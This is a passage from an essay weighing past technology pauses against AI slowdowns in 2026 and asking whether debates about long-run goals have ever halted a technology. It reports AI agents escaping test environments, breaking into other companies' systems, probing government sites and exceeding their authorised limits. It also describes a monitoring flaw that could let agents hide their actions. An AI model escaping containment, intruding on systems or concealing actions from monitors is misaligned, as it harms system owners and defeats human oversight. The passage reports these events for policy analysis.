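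The original pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger, such as using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules in June 1976. The harms that Berg's group feared never appeared, and the NIH relaxed the rules within a few years. Researchers lost a year or two on some experiments. The delay probably did little harm to patients, since bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978.

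The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, so the meeting was about laboratory safety. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a more public debate. In 1976 its council suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel let the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. The pause gave residents time to deliberate, but the panel mostly considered whether the laboratories would endanger people nearby.

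In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so controlling atomic energy would not have required governments to persuade thousands of laboratories. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the mines, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed destroying the bombs first and setting up the controls afterward. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted.

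Neither country paused development during the talks. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, and the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949. The American lead didn't help, because the United States would give it up only after verification was in place, and the Soviet Union insisted that it do so first. The talks covered more than safety, since the plan would have moved an entire industry from nations to an international body. But the two sides were mainly trying to prevent a war, and had not agreed on what kind of world they wanted afterwards.

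Kokotajlo thinks a country leading in AI has selfish reasons to hold back that President Truman lacked with nuclear weapons. A country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to attack it, and a president can't easily use them to become a dictator at home. He thinks AI could attack the country that built it, and could make it possible for a president to become a dictator. He prefers a comparison with the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly against a common enemy even though the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project. The comparison supports his case only if today's rival governments come to see uncontrolled AI as a common enemy.

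The restraint on heritable human genome editing has lasted much longer. Such editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person could pass on. In December 2015 an international summit in Washington declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad social agreement that the use was appropriate. It said laboratory research could continue. The Statement on Superintelligence, published ten years later, sets very similar conditions.

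In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, partly because doctors had simpler and safer ways to prevent infection, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Most countries already had rules against what he did. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in a 2020 survey that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice, five of them with exceptions.

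National academies and the World Health Organization used the time to write reports on ethics and regulation as well as safety. The delay has harmed few people so far, because most couples who might pass on a serious genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. Editing embryos would matter most to the small number of couples for whom screening can't work.

People did debate long-run goals in this case. They asked whether parents should choose their children's traits, what that would mean for disabled people, and whether the rich would buy biological advantages for their descendants. Some governments had taken a position before the technology worked. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty from 1997, forbids deliberate changes to the genomes of people's descendants.

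Mirror life is the newest case, and the only one where scientists called for restraint long before anyone could build what they feared. Many of the molecules in living cells come in left- and right-handed forms, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the other. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to detect such a bacterium and that its natural predators might be unable to digest it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants. They thought making one was at least a decade away, but asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for such work, unless new evidence showed that mirror bacteria would be safe.

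Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up the project. Scientists have since met in Paris and Manchester to discuss which research to restrict. Researchers have lost little, because the warning doesn't cover making individual mirror-image molecules, some of which might become longer-lasting drugs. The debate has been almost entirely about safety.

All three biological pauses had advantages that a pause in AI would lack. There were few laboratories, scientists depended on public funders and on each other's approval, and hardly anyone was making money from the work. Genentech, the first major company to use recombinant DNA, opened in April 1976, two months before the American rules came out. A year later, a university team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the National Institutes of Health hadn't yet certified.

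### What companies and governments did in 2026

AI companies began to pause their own work in the summer of 2026, when a great deal of money was already at stake. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had left a closed test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training.

A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It says that industry, governments and society may need more time to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight, but that no company or country can easily slow down alone. The letter asks the US government to support international work on technical and governance methods for controlling how fast automated AI research advances. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination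 to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) describes it as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the employees' letter the most important open letter in years and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI also helped shape the wording. The companies' support makes the letter more likely to have an effect, but it may also explain why the request is so mild.

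OpenAI announced more restrictions in August, pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). For two weeks it stopped one kind of training, meant to prepare models for release, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also exceeded their authorised limits during tests, stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

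In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after agents probed government websites and a research model gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months. Training resumed on 1 October, less than two weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause the company blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws this exposed. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified this.

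Between the two pauses at OpenAI, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes that difficult.
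3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of misbehaving agents could take over much of the internet. He hoped a slower pace would allow public deliberation, but he described no process for it.

Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from some misuse, but it would not slow an intelligence explosion, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

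In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown designed by the leading companies could protect their lead. This is a good argument for having someone else set the pace, but it doesn't show that the present pace is safe.

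Governments were less enthusiastic. Trump refused, as described earlier. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary by the blogger Alberto. Amodei also wanted to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, so the suspicion isn't surprising. Under his plan, China would cooperate on safety while the United States tried to keep it behind. The Baruch Plan failed over the same difficulty of who gives up what.

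In late September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It doesn't address how fast the companies may develop AI, and they can break it without legal consequences. The federal review of new frontier models, which followed an executive order in June, was also voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained that the administration hadn't published it.

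The United States and China agreed in the same month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue talks, with the next due by November. The channel could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack. It doesn't require either to slow down, but a habit of reporting incidents might make later verification easier.

Some American states have binding laws on frontier AI, but the lead lawmakers behind three of these laws don't think they are enough. In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated efforts to set the pace of AI development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and they asked AI companies to organise these efforts themselves.

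By November Amodei was asking for a federal law. His outline includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a more general control on the pace of development. Outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and he welcomed the channel with China. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* replies that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence in order to lead others towards better safety, and that the standard Anthropic wants them to reach is "woefully inadequate".

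### Have questions about goals ever stopped anything?

Scientists stopped work on recombinant DNA and mirror life because they feared an accident, and AI companies stopped training because their agents had got out of control. None of them stopped to decide what they wanted in the long run. Genome editing is a partial exception. The Oviedo Convention came before the tools existed, and the 2015 summit required social agreement as well as safety, so disagreement about goals was clearly one reason people held back.

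It's hard to tell how much evidence the bans on heritable genome editing provide that people can hold back a technology because of its effect on the future of humanity. Nobody has shown that such editing is safe, so most supporters of the bans can currently give safety as a sufficient reason. The evidence would be much stronger if researchers showed that it was safe and countries kept their bans.

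Safety is an easier reason to agree on because people with different ideals can share it. Berg's colleagues didn't need a common view of humanity's future to avoid spreading cancer genes. A safety pause can also end when the evidence improves, while a debate about ideals may have no clear end. An accident in one laboratory or company, such as OpenAI's, gives everyone a specific event to respond to, but there has been no comparable event for long-run questions such as how to divide the galaxies.

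Restraining genome editing also required very little sacrifice, because few people needed it, the main alternative worked well, and no large industry depended on it. A halt to frontier AI would affect trillions of dollars and possibly the treatment of millions of patients. So the one case where goals helped restrain a technology doesn't show that they could restrain AI, though it suggests they might be enough for a narrow ban, such as one on interstellar probes.

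The 2026 record doesn't show that a halt to let people settle their long-run goals would fail, because almost nobody with the power to arrange one was trying. The letter, the pauses and Amodei's proposals were all about safety and oversight, and none involved asking governments to wait for that kind of deliberation.

People could still use a pause for more than its official purpose. Residents of Cambridge held hearings while scientists waited, and ethicists debated human enhancement while biologists studied the errors that genome editing can cause. The two weeks OpenAI spent on extra security work were too short for anything similar. A safety pause of several years would allow it, but only if somebody organised the debate before safety researchers finished their work and the reason for waiting disappeared.

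### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could make things worse, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. The precedents make some of them look more serious than others.

Several of the problems on Bostrom's list involve evasion. Work might move underground or to less cooperative states, and an international agreement could reward cheaters or cause a conflict over accusations of cheating. He Jiankui's case shows that one person can break a rule that nearly every other scientist accepts. But he broke it on a small scale and announced it himself, and the births of three gene-edited children did not start a race. An AI developer that cheated could gain a decisive advantage, so the same rate of cheating would be far more dangerous. AI also adds a problem that isn't on Bostrom's list, which is that the systems themselves may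 get around the controls. One of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A company could therefore believe it had paused some activity when it hadn't.

A pause that exempted national security could shift the work to secret military projects with less oversight, more interest in destructive uses and perhaps less competent safety research. Calls for a pause could also convince governments that the technology was too important to leave to others. In the 1970s, while Western biologists were discussing laboratory safety at Asilomar, the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme that used the new genetics and eventually employed tens of thousands of people, in violation of a treaty it had signed in 1972. The biologists' pause neither caused nor prevented this. In 2026, the unpublished American review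 framework gave the federal government early access to frontier models. That isn't evidence of a military project, but outsiders would find it difficult to notice one.

Bostrom also worries that warnings could lose credibility. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, or if people ignore a warning and nothing terrible happens, they may not listen the next time. Bad rules could have the same effect by creating paperwork without reducing danger. But early warnings seem to lose less credibility than Bostrom fears if later events support them. The feared accidents with recombinant DNA never happened, and James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, came to regret the whole affair. Yet fifty years later, leading biologists were willing to issue another warning, this time about mirror life. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in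 training the largest AI models. Developers carried on, and no catastrophe followed. Amodei still thinks the request made little sense, but three years after the letter he was calling for a slowdown himself.

The biological precedents are a poor guide to the effects of accumulated computing power, because a stockpile of test tubes doesn't make the next experiment a hundred times faster. The amount of hardware companies would accumulate during a pause depends mostly on its length. At the recent growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year, a two-week pause adds about 4% and a month adds 8%, which hardly matters. Ten years would multiply the total more than 9,000-fold. Short pauses by single companies therefore mostly avoid this problem, while long international ones need a limit on hardware or a way to destroy it if the agreement fails, as Plan A proposes.

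The opposite fear is that a pause would never end. Robin Hanson makes this argument about the long reflection, and Bostrom applies it to AI. Strong enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism, or people might keep finding reasons to wait. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but always wants another minute. The delay could continue even if everyone were consistent. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, and would personally benefit from waiting a few decades, their successors will have the same reason to wait once those decades have passed.

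Genome editing gives this some support. The 2015 summit set no date for reviewing the evidence and no measure of social agreement, and the restraint continues more than ten years later. In 2019 a group of scientists proposed a fixed term of perhaps five years instead, and in 2025 several organisations representing gene therapy researchers and companies asked for ten. Open-ended restraint may be the right policy for a technology with few uses, but the same vague condition could delay AI medicine for a very long time. The AI pauses of 2026 had the opposite weakness. The company that was losing money by waiting ended them within weeks.

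Bostrom thinks the risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. The risk is lowest when a leading company uses up its own lead by pausing, because competitors will catch up. It is higher with a government moratorium, especially one that comes from a popular movement against AI rather than a technical judgement about safety, and highest with a strict worldwide ban, since no country would be left to continue the work. If American and Chinese projects are level and neither can stop alone without falling behind, he suggests that both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.
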